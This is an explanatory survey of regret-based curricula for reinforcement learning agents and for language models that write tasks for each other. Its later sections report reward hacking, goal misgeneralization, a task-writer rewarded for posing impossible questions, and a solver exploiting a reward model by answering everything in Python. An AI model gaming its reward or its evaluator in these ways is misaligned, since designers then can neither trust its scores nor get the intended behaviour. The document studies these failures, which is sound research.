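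The last experiment used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while the level distorted its actions. On others it had to make a choice without any clue, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the robot's average return over ten runs when it walked without distortion.

| Robot | Robust replay | Minimax | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
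| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These results show that stagnation can happen, but the researchers designed the tasks to cause it. They acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level. They also didn't compare ReMiDi with training on random levels, which would have spent about half of the maze training on ordinary mazes. The experiments therefore don't show that ReMiDi is better than ignoring regret in such cases.

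Rewarding the teacher for variety, as Monette and colleagues do, would also keep some ordinary mazes in training. Beukman and colleagues accept that this could help, but expect the teacher to keep wasting practice on levels where the student can't improve.

ReMiDi also has to determine which trajectories are possible on earlier levels. In a deterministic simulator, it can do this by replaying the student's actions on those levels. If events are random, it would need to fix the random seed as part of the level or learn a model of which trajectories are likely. Like other UED guarantees, the theorems apply only at equilibrium, which ReMiDi has to reach several times instead of once.

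### A curriculum that teaches false odds

When a student has to guess, its best guess depends on how likely each answer is, and a teacher that chooses the hidden answers changes those likelihoods. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. They give the example of a self-driving car and black ice, which is hard to see in advance. If training includes far more ice than real roads have, the car may learn to drive slowly even in good weather.

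The shift does harm only when the student's observations leave the feature in question uncertain and the best action depends on that feature. Extra practice on long mazes, for example, doesn't mislead a student that can recognise a short maze as short.

Jiang and colleagues built a test in which the student goes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the student can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct on 70% of levels in the real distribution.

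| Share of levels where the apple is correct | Average return, always apple | Average return, always banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (true odds) | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 77% (10 in 13) | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.50 |

If a curriculum raised the apple's share to 85%, the student would learn to choose apples. It would then earn 2.10 under the true odds, 30% less than a student that always chose bananas.

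Maximizing regret can lead the teacher to distort the odds in this way. While the student always chooses bananas, its regret is 3 on levels where the apple is correct and 0 on the rest, so the teacher selects apple levels. Once the student switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the teacher selects those instead. In the experiments, the share of apple levels swung widely under robust replay.

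At equilibrium, the teacher would make the apple correct on 10 levels in 13, and the student would choose it 3 times in 13. The student would have an irreducible regret of about 2.3 on both kinds of level, as in the T-mazes. This student would earn about 2.79 under the true odds, not far below 3.00, so most of the damage in this game probably comes from the swings during training.

### SAMPLR

The simplest correction is to sample the hidden feature from its true distribution instead of letting the teacher set it. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It would also solve the T-maze problem if the goal were equally likely to be on either side. The teacher could then choose a T-maze but not the goal's side, so no policy could average more than 0 on it. Exact regret would be zero, and the teacher would move on to ordinary mazes.

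Naive grounding also prevents the teacher from choosing rare conditions that would be good practice, such as a very icy road. SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher keep this choice but corrects what the student learns from it. It aims to maximise, after every trajectory τ,

the average return over hidden settings θ′ drawn from P(θ′ | τ)

where P gives the true odds of each setting, updated by what has happened so far. On an icy racetrack, each training step works like this:

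1. The car is somewhere on a track that the replay method selected, perhaps one with a lot of ice.
2. The program copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
3. In the copy, it redraws the ice on every part of the track that the car hasn't reached, using the updated true odds.
4. The student chooses an action, and the copy determines the reward and next state that the student trains on.

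In the experiment, each track has its own rate of ice, drawn from a distribution with an average of 1 in 16, or about 6%. After a car has crossed n segments of road, k of them icy, the expected rate for the rest is (1 + k)/(16 + n). If 10 of the first 20 segments were icy, the expected rate is 11/36, or about 31%. The student gets practice in the unusual situations that icy tracks produce, but still learns realistic odds for what comes next.

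Jiang and colleagues prove that if the student's policy is within ε of the best on the levels with the highest regret, it is within ε of the best on every level, including rare ones. Here, the best policy makes the best choice given the true odds and what the student has observed, without access to the hidden answer.

### Fruit and black ice

In the fruit game, ordinary robust replay did worst after 200 million steps of training. Students trained on random levels reached an average return of only about 1.0, because they struggled to get through the rooms. Students trained using replay with naive grounding learned to get through more rooms and to choose the banana whenever they reached the fruit. SAMPLR works the same way as naive grounding in this game, because the hidden answer affects only the final reward.

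On the racetracks, the car can't brake or accelerate on ice. The researchers trained ten students per method and tested them on the Formula One circuits, at realistic ice rates and at much higher ones:

| Ice on the test circuits | Random levels | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic rates | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
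| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at realistic ice rates and did significantly better than the other methods at 40% ice and above. The result at 40% is the most useful. No method averaged a positive return at 60% or 80%, so being the best there means little. The result at 20% is a weaker test because the researchers had chosen their settings on three of the circuits with 20% ice.

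Replay gave students less ice than random training did, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and so allow higher regret. This distorted the odds in the opposite direction from the self-driving example, so a designer can't assume that a regret teacher will make students too cautious.

SAMPLR took 42 hours per run, compared with about 24 for the other methods. It needs a simulator it can reset to an exact state and the true probabilities of the hidden features. In the racing experiment it had both, along with perfectly calculated updated probabilities. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the supposedly true probabilities come from biased data, the student will inherit the bias.

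Beukman and colleagues add that SAMPLR assumes the teacher gives every real level some chance of appearing. A teacher that proposes only T-mazes breaks this assumption. Even with the correct odds at the junction, the agent gets no practice in ordinary mazes.

### Later work

Designers often have examples of real levels but don't know the odds of each kind. *DRED* (2024) trains a generator on a limited sample of such levels to produce new ones with a similar distribution. The student trains on these levels, which are selected adaptively from a buffer. This limits how far the curriculum drifts from real conditions, but the result depends on how well the sample represents them.

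*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) deals with hidden factors that affect both what the student sees and what its actions achieve. Changing a visible feature, such as the colour of a box in Sokoban, can then break its link to the hidden factor, so the student learns a rule that is wrong for the real task. The method uses a causal diagram to find and exclude such changes. In tests with four existing curriculum generators, students failed to learn the coloured Sokoban task until the researchers removed the levels with altered box colours. However, the method has to be given the diagram, just as SAMPLR has to be given the odds.

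*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) drops the requirement for a single policy and considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. On the T-mazes, any one such policy has a maximum regret of 2, but a pair of policies, one for each direction, includes an optimal policy for each maze. The pair helps only if something outside the student's own observations, such as a trial run, can show which policy to use.

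## Cheese mazes: does regret training teach the intended goal?

A student in a T-maze fails because it can't see where the goal is, but even a student that sees the whole level can learn the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behavior in nearly all of its training levels. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" then earn almost the same average return, so the mouse may learn either.

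### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it still acts capably in a new situation but gets a low reward because it seems to be pursuing a different goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead.

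In one experiment, an agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of every level ran to the end and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. A third agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

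DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards.

The learned goal can also be a mixture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 tiles. The network goes to the top right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

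Predicting which goal an agent will learn is difficult. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze and then offered them pairs of other objects. Their agents relied more on shape than colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem relied more on colour. Preferences from a first round of training persisted after a second round with a different goal. A mouse that has learned to head for the corner could therefore keep that preference even after the teacher starts moving the cheese.

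More varied levels help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. A designer also has to know which feature to vary, while a regret teacher might find that feature without the designer specifying it.

### Why a regret teacher should move the cheese

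Take a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there. It earns 1 for reaching the cheese, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step. These levels are invented:

| Level | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 10 steps away | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Cheese sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one random level in 1,000 is of the second kind, going to the corner lowers the mouse's average return by only about 0.001, so the training signal to change is weak. A teacher that maximises regret would choose the second kind every time until the mouse learned to go to the cheese, and it would not need to be given the information that the mouse prefers corners.

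In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove theorems based on this idea and test it. They call the intended goal the true goal, and the goal that usually goes with it the proxy goal. On an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On a "distinguishing" level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true-goal return more than C below the maximum.

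### The two theorems

Theorem 1 is about ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of telling levels in training and β their share in later use. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training;
- pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later use;
- falls more than β × C short of the best average return there.

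For example, with α = 0.1%, ε = 0.5%, β = 90% and C = 0.8, a policy can be within 0.005 of the best in training but more than 0.72 below it in use.

To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on ordinary levels, by definition, and at most 1 on telling levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

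Theorem 2 is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then its average return is within ε of the best on any mix of levels. This requires that

- the student sees everything relevant about the level;
- the levels it will meet in use are among those the teacher can choose;
- the teacher finds the levels with the highest regret. If it can miss the maximum by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

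The proof first assumes that the student sees the whole level. The student can then follow the best policy for each level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret over any distribution of levels is also at most ε. If the student can't see the whole level, the bound loosens by the irreducible regret gap described for the T-mazes.

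Both theorems are about lost return, not the student's goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as low. The theorems avoid this problem by giving the loss as a number. But a mouse with the wrong goal can still satisfy Theorem 2 if that goal never reduces its return by more than ε.

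The same ε is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem. A mouse that fails on one maze in 1,000 is within 0.001 of the best average return, but its largest regret is close to 1. To bring its largest regret down to 0.001, it would have to play almost perfectly in every maze. Theorem 2 therefore shows that minimax regret is the right target, but not that training can get close to it. A weaker target would not be enough, because a companion result shows that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must also be within ε of minimax regret.

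### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three worlds on a 13 by 13 grid, where each tile had about a 25% chance of being a wall. The student controlled a mouse for at most 128 steps and saw the whole grid.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese. On ordinary levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and on telling levels it can be anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse again earns 1 for the cheese, but touching the dish also ends the attempt. The cheese lies on the dish on ordinary levels and usually apart from it on telling ones.
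- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a sensible plan. Telling levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of telling levels in the random generator from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained students with domain randomization, robust replay and ACCEL, then tested them on levels from the telling generator.

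Replay and ACCEL each used two estimates of regret. The sampled estimate is the highest return the student has ever had on a level minus its latest average return there. The exact estimate replaces that highest return with the best possible return, which a program can compute in these worlds. In the two cheese worlds this takes a shortest-path search, while in Keys and Chests the program compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things.

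### How rare telling levels can be

Students trained on random levels learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the students still did well on ordinary levels but scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing levels.

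The regret methods generally still worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, replay and ACCEL both taught the right goal at 1% with either estimate, and some combinations did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret taught the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. Robust replay with the sampled estimate was the least robust of the regret methods overall, and the sampled estimate worked especially poorly in Keys and Chests.

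With the paper's settings, a run of 200 million training steps samples about 1.6 million new levels, and at the lowest share only about 16 of them would be telling. ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse's starting point but left the cheese where it was, so an edited copy of a telling level was normally telling too. Edited copies of a few telling levels could therefore come to make up a large part of the buffer.

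Longer training on random levels helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% telling levels, students gradually learned the right goal after the first 200 million steps. With a smaller share of telling levels, students trained for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than those trained with most regret methods for 200 million. The step counts leave out the extra attempts that regret methods run to score levels, but in the cheese worlds these only doubled the running time, from about 40 minutes to 80.

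The advantage of regret is better established than the exact thresholds, which depend on how the researchers built the worlds. In Cheese on a Dish, the student's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the student more likely to pursue the dish. When the input showed each position once, even students trained on random levels were fairly robust at low shares. The repetition made random training much worse but hardly affected the regret methods.

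For each method and share, the researchers tested one student from Cheese in the Corner on 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Students trained with better methods succeeded at more positions, but even some of the generally successful students failed at certain ones.

### Where ACCEL did worse than random levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization. Like MaxMC, the sampled estimate is high only if the student has already had a good attempt on the level. With three chests among ten keys, a mouse that collects keys for their own sake is unlikely to have one by chance. These invented numbers show how the ranking can reverse:

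| Level | Best possible return | Student's best so far | Latest average | Exact regret | Sampled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The telling level ranks first by exact regret but last by sampled regret. When replay and ACCEL used the sampled estimate in this world, neither chose telling levels more often than random sampling did. ACCEL did worse than replay, probably because it also fills its buffer with edited copies of levels the estimate ranks highly. ACCEL was robust when it used exact regret, so the sampled estimate caused the failure.

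Scores based on the student's value predictions could also fail because those predictions can reflect the wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the value network predicted high returns near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. A mouse with the same fault would predict a reward in an empty corner and receive none. Positive value loss ignores returns that fall short of predictions, so it could overlook the levels that reveal the wrong goal. Maximised negative advantage, the score from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, counts such shortfalls on levels the mouse has solved before. It might do better, but it came out after these experiments.

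### Edits that can move the cheese

If the generator never produces telling levels, replay has none to select. ACCEL also fails when its edits can't turn an ordinary level into a telling one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit. In each case, ACCEL made 12 small changes to a level.

In one variant, the last change reset the level's type, making it telling only as often as the generator would. Most copies of telling levels therefore became ordinary, so this variant did worse than the main version. Another variant reset the type only some of the time and performed between the two.

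In a third variant, the last change moved the cheese to a random position or, in Keys and Chests, made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. With either regret estimate, this variant filled its buffer with levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, even when the generator produced none.

That last result shows that a regret teacher can use levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, even when it has to make those levels itself. It is weaker evidence that regret was needed, because a designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese can also write a generator that places it randomly. Regret would have a larger advantage in a simulator with thousands of features to vary, where random changes would rarely affect the one that matters.

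### Minimax return leaves the wrong goal in place

An appendix to the paper proves that a teacher that minimises return need not teach the intended goal, even though a student that ignores the cheese gets a low return on levels that reveal this. A perfect student does worst on the levels with the lowest maximum return, and a maximin policy need only match that return on all other levels.

Suppose the best possible return is 0.3 on the hardest level and 1 on a level that distinguishes seeking the cheese from going to the corner. A policy that gets 0.3 on both is maximin-optimal, even though its regret on the second level is 0.7. If the cheese is sealed off in the hardest level, the best possible return there is 0, so always going to the corner is as good as any other policy by the maximin criterion.

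The researchers tested this by having replay and two versions of ACCEL favor levels with low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The students performed badly even on ordinary levels. They hadn't learned to pursue any goal well, so this experiment shows the familiar collapse of a minimax teacher rather than a capable mouse with the wrong goal.

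### When the reward itself is wrong

The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal or identify in advance the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. But those levels must be available for training, and the reward must be correct on them.

The first assumption fails if every level available in training is ordinary. The mouse could then have zero regret on every level and still prefer the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this case may need other methods, such as letting an agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

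The second assumption is harder to check, because designers are most likely to make mistakes about situations they rarely see. Suppose a bug gives the mouse a reward of 10 for touching a yellow tile, which appears in one maze in 100,000. Training on random mazes would rarely expose the mouse to the bug. But regret in the yellow-tile mazes would be about 9, so a regret teacher would choose them repeatedly until the mouse learned to run to yellow tiles. Theorem 2 would still hold, but it would guarantee good performance on the reward as written, including the bug. The designer might at least notice that the teacher kept choosing mazes with yellow tiles.

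In reward hacking, the agent does well on the written reward but badly on the intended one. A regret teacher can't detect this, because it measures regret with the written reward. It can detect a misgeneralized goal, because an agent with such a goal does badly on the written reward itself.

One response is to train against a range of possible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy and assume that the written and intended rewards have a correlation of r on the situations it visits. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. Its improvement over the reference policy, measured by the intended reward, is at least

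r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average written reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 and both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If r = 0.8 and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 when D = 2. When D = 5, the bound is −0.4, so the new policy could be worse than the reference policy. The same written reward therefore guarantees less improvement when the new policy behaves more differently from the reference policy.

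This method had better worst-case rewards in five test environments than an earlier one that also penalises departures from a reference policy. But the guarantee covers only policies that stay in situations the reference policy visits. If the reference mouse has only been in mazes with cheese in the corner, the assumed correlation gives no information about the reward in any other maze.

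## Language models that write tasks for other models

When one language model writes questions for another, or for a copy of itself, the writer is the teacher, the solver is the student and each question is a level. Marking an answer can be as hard as producing it, whereas in a maze or on a racetrack the simulator determines whether the student has succeeded.

A task-writing model rewarded more when the solver fails has an incentive to write questions with no answer, such as "What number am I thinking of?", or sound questions with a wrong answer key, where correct answers count as failures. A model rewarded more when the solver succeeds could keep asking trivial questions, such as the sum of 2 and 2. A reward that peaks at an intermediate success rate discourages both strategies, but only if the marking is right. Suppose a vague question has two readings, the solver's answers split evenly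 between them, and the key lists only one. The solver then appears to succeed half the time, as it would on a good question of medium difficulty.

Most of the systems below train the solver with GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average, so the solver learns nothing from an impossible question, just as an agent learns nothing from a sealed maze.

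### What four systems pay the writer

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, rewarded the model writing the tasks with the negative of the solver's average score. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write and solve programming tasks, and rewarded it for writing tasks that it solved only some of the time. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, rewarded the writer most when half of the solver's answers to a maths question agreed. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, introduced eva, which picks prompts by estimated regret and rewrites them.

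In the table, p is the share of the solver's answers that count as correct. Language Self-Play and eva use graded scores, so their rows treat each score as 0 or 1.

| System | Payoff for a question | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | What marks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | −p | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | A reward model |
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 if p = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Python |
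| R-Zero | 1 − 2 × (distance of p from 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | A majority vote |
| eva | best score − average score | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A reward model |

Of the four, only eva is designed to estimate regret. Language Self-Play uses the minimax payoff, and Absolute Zero uses the success rate. R-Zero uses the rate of agreement with the majority answer, which equals the success rate only when that answer is right.

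With 0-or-1 scores, however, eva's formula and Absolute Zero's give the same values. If at least one answer is correct, the best score is 1 and the average is p, so the difference is 1 − p. If none is correct, the best score and the average are both 0, so the difference is 0. PAIRED took its best score from a second agent, which could solve levels that the student always failed. Here one model supplies both the best score and the average, so a solvable question that it has never solved gets 0.

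### Paying for failure

In Language Self-Play, a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is prompted to write an instruction and then answers it. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the result. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Kuba and colleagues consider this penalty essential, because otherwise the model could write meaningless instructions that happen to lead to low scores.

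Their sample prompts show the drift toward extremely hard or impossible tasks that a minimax payoff encourages. After 500 iterations, the writer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver described both later tasks as extremely difficult "if not impossible" but still attempted them. Its submarine design gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times.

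In some runs, play eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever they were about, because that model gave such answers high scores.

The researchers fixed this by adding a second score. The original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, and the rating is added to the usual rewards of both the writer and the solver. Only two of the seven points concern the instruction, which must be clear and contain an identifiable task. The other five concern the answer, so the score partly rewards the writer for the solver's success. The researchers found that training could continue more or less indefinitely with this score.

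The measured gains are modest. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the original model would beat itself a third of the time, with ties counted separately. Self-play raised the win rate against the original model to 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. When self-play started from the Alpaca-trained model, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the quality score and fell to 40.0% without it.

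*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the minimax payoff but filters the questions the solver trains on. The writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then answers each question in a large new pool several times and trains only on those where its scores vary most. When scores are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the solver's success rate, so this ranks questions exactly as learnability does. An impossible question still gets the writer the full reward, but it rarely reaches the solver's training set.

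J-Zero also retrains the judge that gives the scores. It uses pairs of answers whose order of quality the researchers assume from how the models produced them:

- the solver's answer should beat the writer's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions;
- an answer assembled from solved sub-questions should beat one written in a single attempt.

Both assumptions can fail, but neither depends on the judge's own judgments, so the judge's existing errors don't feed back directly into its training. J-Zero scored on average 4.2 points higher than the alternative self-play methods on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods got worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute its sustained improvement mainly to the judge's retraining. Although the method's name refers to "zero data", the judge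 was initially a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data.

### Absolute Zero: running the code

Absolute Zero avoids judges by using tasks that a computer can check. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply the missing part:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
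- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The writer proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. A task counts as valid only if the program finishes without an error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output when run twice. Invalid proposals incur a penalty. In abduction tasks, Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output, even if it differs from the writer's.

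The payoff formula jumps from 0 to nearly 1 as soon as the solver succeeds once, which seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible. But the program estimates p from a limited number of attempts, n, and a very hard task usually fails them all. If the true success rate is p, the expected payoff is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this rises from 0.07 at a success rate of 1% to a peak of 0.65 at about 26%, then falls to 0.50 at 50%. The writer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With more attempts, the peak moves towards harder tasks.

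Running the code doesn't close every loophole. A program that returns a random bit passes the repeat test half the time. The solver can then do no better than guess, so the task earns the writer about 0.5 however much the solver practises. Induction tasks can be more ambiguous, because infinitely many programs fit any set of examples. The writer's description is supposed to identify the intended program, but the method doesn't constrain what the description contains.

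Despite these gaps, the method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on code and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced alarming chains of thought, and they call for safety-aware training. This troubling output was in the solver's reasoning and did not involve useless tasks.

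### eva: choosing prompts by regret

Most requests to a chatbot have no output that Python can check. eva deals with such requests by building on human-written prompts, in a loop much like ACCEL's:

1. The solver answers each prompt several times, and a reward model scores the answers.
2. The program samples prompts in proportion to their estimated regret.
3. A language model rewrites the sampled prompts into new ones.
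4. The solver trains on the results.

The estimate is the best score minus the average when the solver generates its answers during training, and the best minus the worst when it trains on answers collected beforehand. The estimate affects only which prompts get rewritten. The rewriting model doesn't train on it, so it can't learn to exploit it.

Starting from 10,000 prompts and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, eva raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 52.6% to 62.4% in the first setting and from 51.6% to 60.1% in the second. In the second, Ye and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing prompts:

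| Prompts chosen for rewriting | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before eva) | 51.6% |
| All equally likely | 57.5% |
| Favouring low average scores | 56.7% |
| Favouring high variance in scores | 54.8% |
| Favouring a small gap between best and worst | 52.3% |
| Favouring a large gap between best and worst | 60.1% |

Rewriting prompts chosen at random accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained. The remaining 2.6 points correspond to about 13 of the 500 requests, so the advantage of regret over random choice is less certain than it appears from the 8.5-point total. Favouring prompts with low average scores, as a minimax teacher would, did slightly worse than choosing at random. The poor result for variance is odd, since variance and the gap between best and worst scores both measure spread, but it may be due to noise.

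A large gap can also come from errors in the reward model, especially on unfamiliar prompts. Ye and colleagues keep the reward model fixed but acknowledge that it may need further training as eva's prompts diverge from the original ones. J-Zero retrains its judge, which is one attempt to address this problem.

### R-Zero: when the majority is wrong

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a writer and a solver, and no questions. The solver answers each question the writer produces ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The writer's reward is the payoff in the first table minus a penalty for repetition, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. After training the writer, the program generates 8,000 questions and keeps those where between three and seven of the ten answers match. The solver then trains on these questions to give the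 most common answer.

These invented examples show how a faulty question can get through:

| Question | Solver's ten answers | True success rate | Agreement | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answer 12 | 12 five times, five others | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Sound, answer 15 | 12 five times, five other wrong answers | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Two readings, giving 12 and 15 | 12 six times, 15 four times | undefined | 60% | 0.8 |
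| Easy, answer 12 | 12 ten times | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| No answer exists | ten different answers | 0% | 10% | 0.2 |

The second question is too hard for the solver, but it gets the highest payoff, passes the filter and trains the solver to give a wrong answer. The filter works better on the last question, where the answers are scattered. Huang and colleagues point out that low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question. Removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7.

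The researchers measured how often the majority's answer was right by comparing it with answers from stronger models. One check used GPT-4o on 200 questions per round. Another used Gemini, and the table shows its results alongside the solver's average maths score. The table's last two columns cover a variant in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Correct keys, GPT-4o check | Correct keys, Gemini check | Maths score | Correct keys, single model | Maths score, single model |
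|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

The two checks differ by up to 14 points, and GPT-4o and Gemini can be wrong, but both checks show a steep fall. Part of the cause is that the questions became harder, which the writer's payoff is designed to encourage. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's. Huang and colleagues suspect the single-model variant did worse because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

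R-Zero still produced gains before it declined. In the main comparison, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained writer, the average rose only to 45.0, so most of the improvement depended on training the writer.

Wrong answer keys don't fully explain the later decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after its first round, when 71% of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model performed best when only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces the variety of a model's output and amplifies its biases. Larger models took longer to decline, but all of those tested eventually did.

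### Making the vote more reliable

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, used human-verified answers to measure the problem in their own system, DiagEvo, which keeps R-Zero's payoff. They first ran a version close to R-Zero on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the share of correct keys fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5. This confirms the trend without relying solely on another model's judgement, though the fall was slower than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The paper also illustrates a kind of useless question that looks harmless, in which story text makes the problem longer but not mathematically harder.

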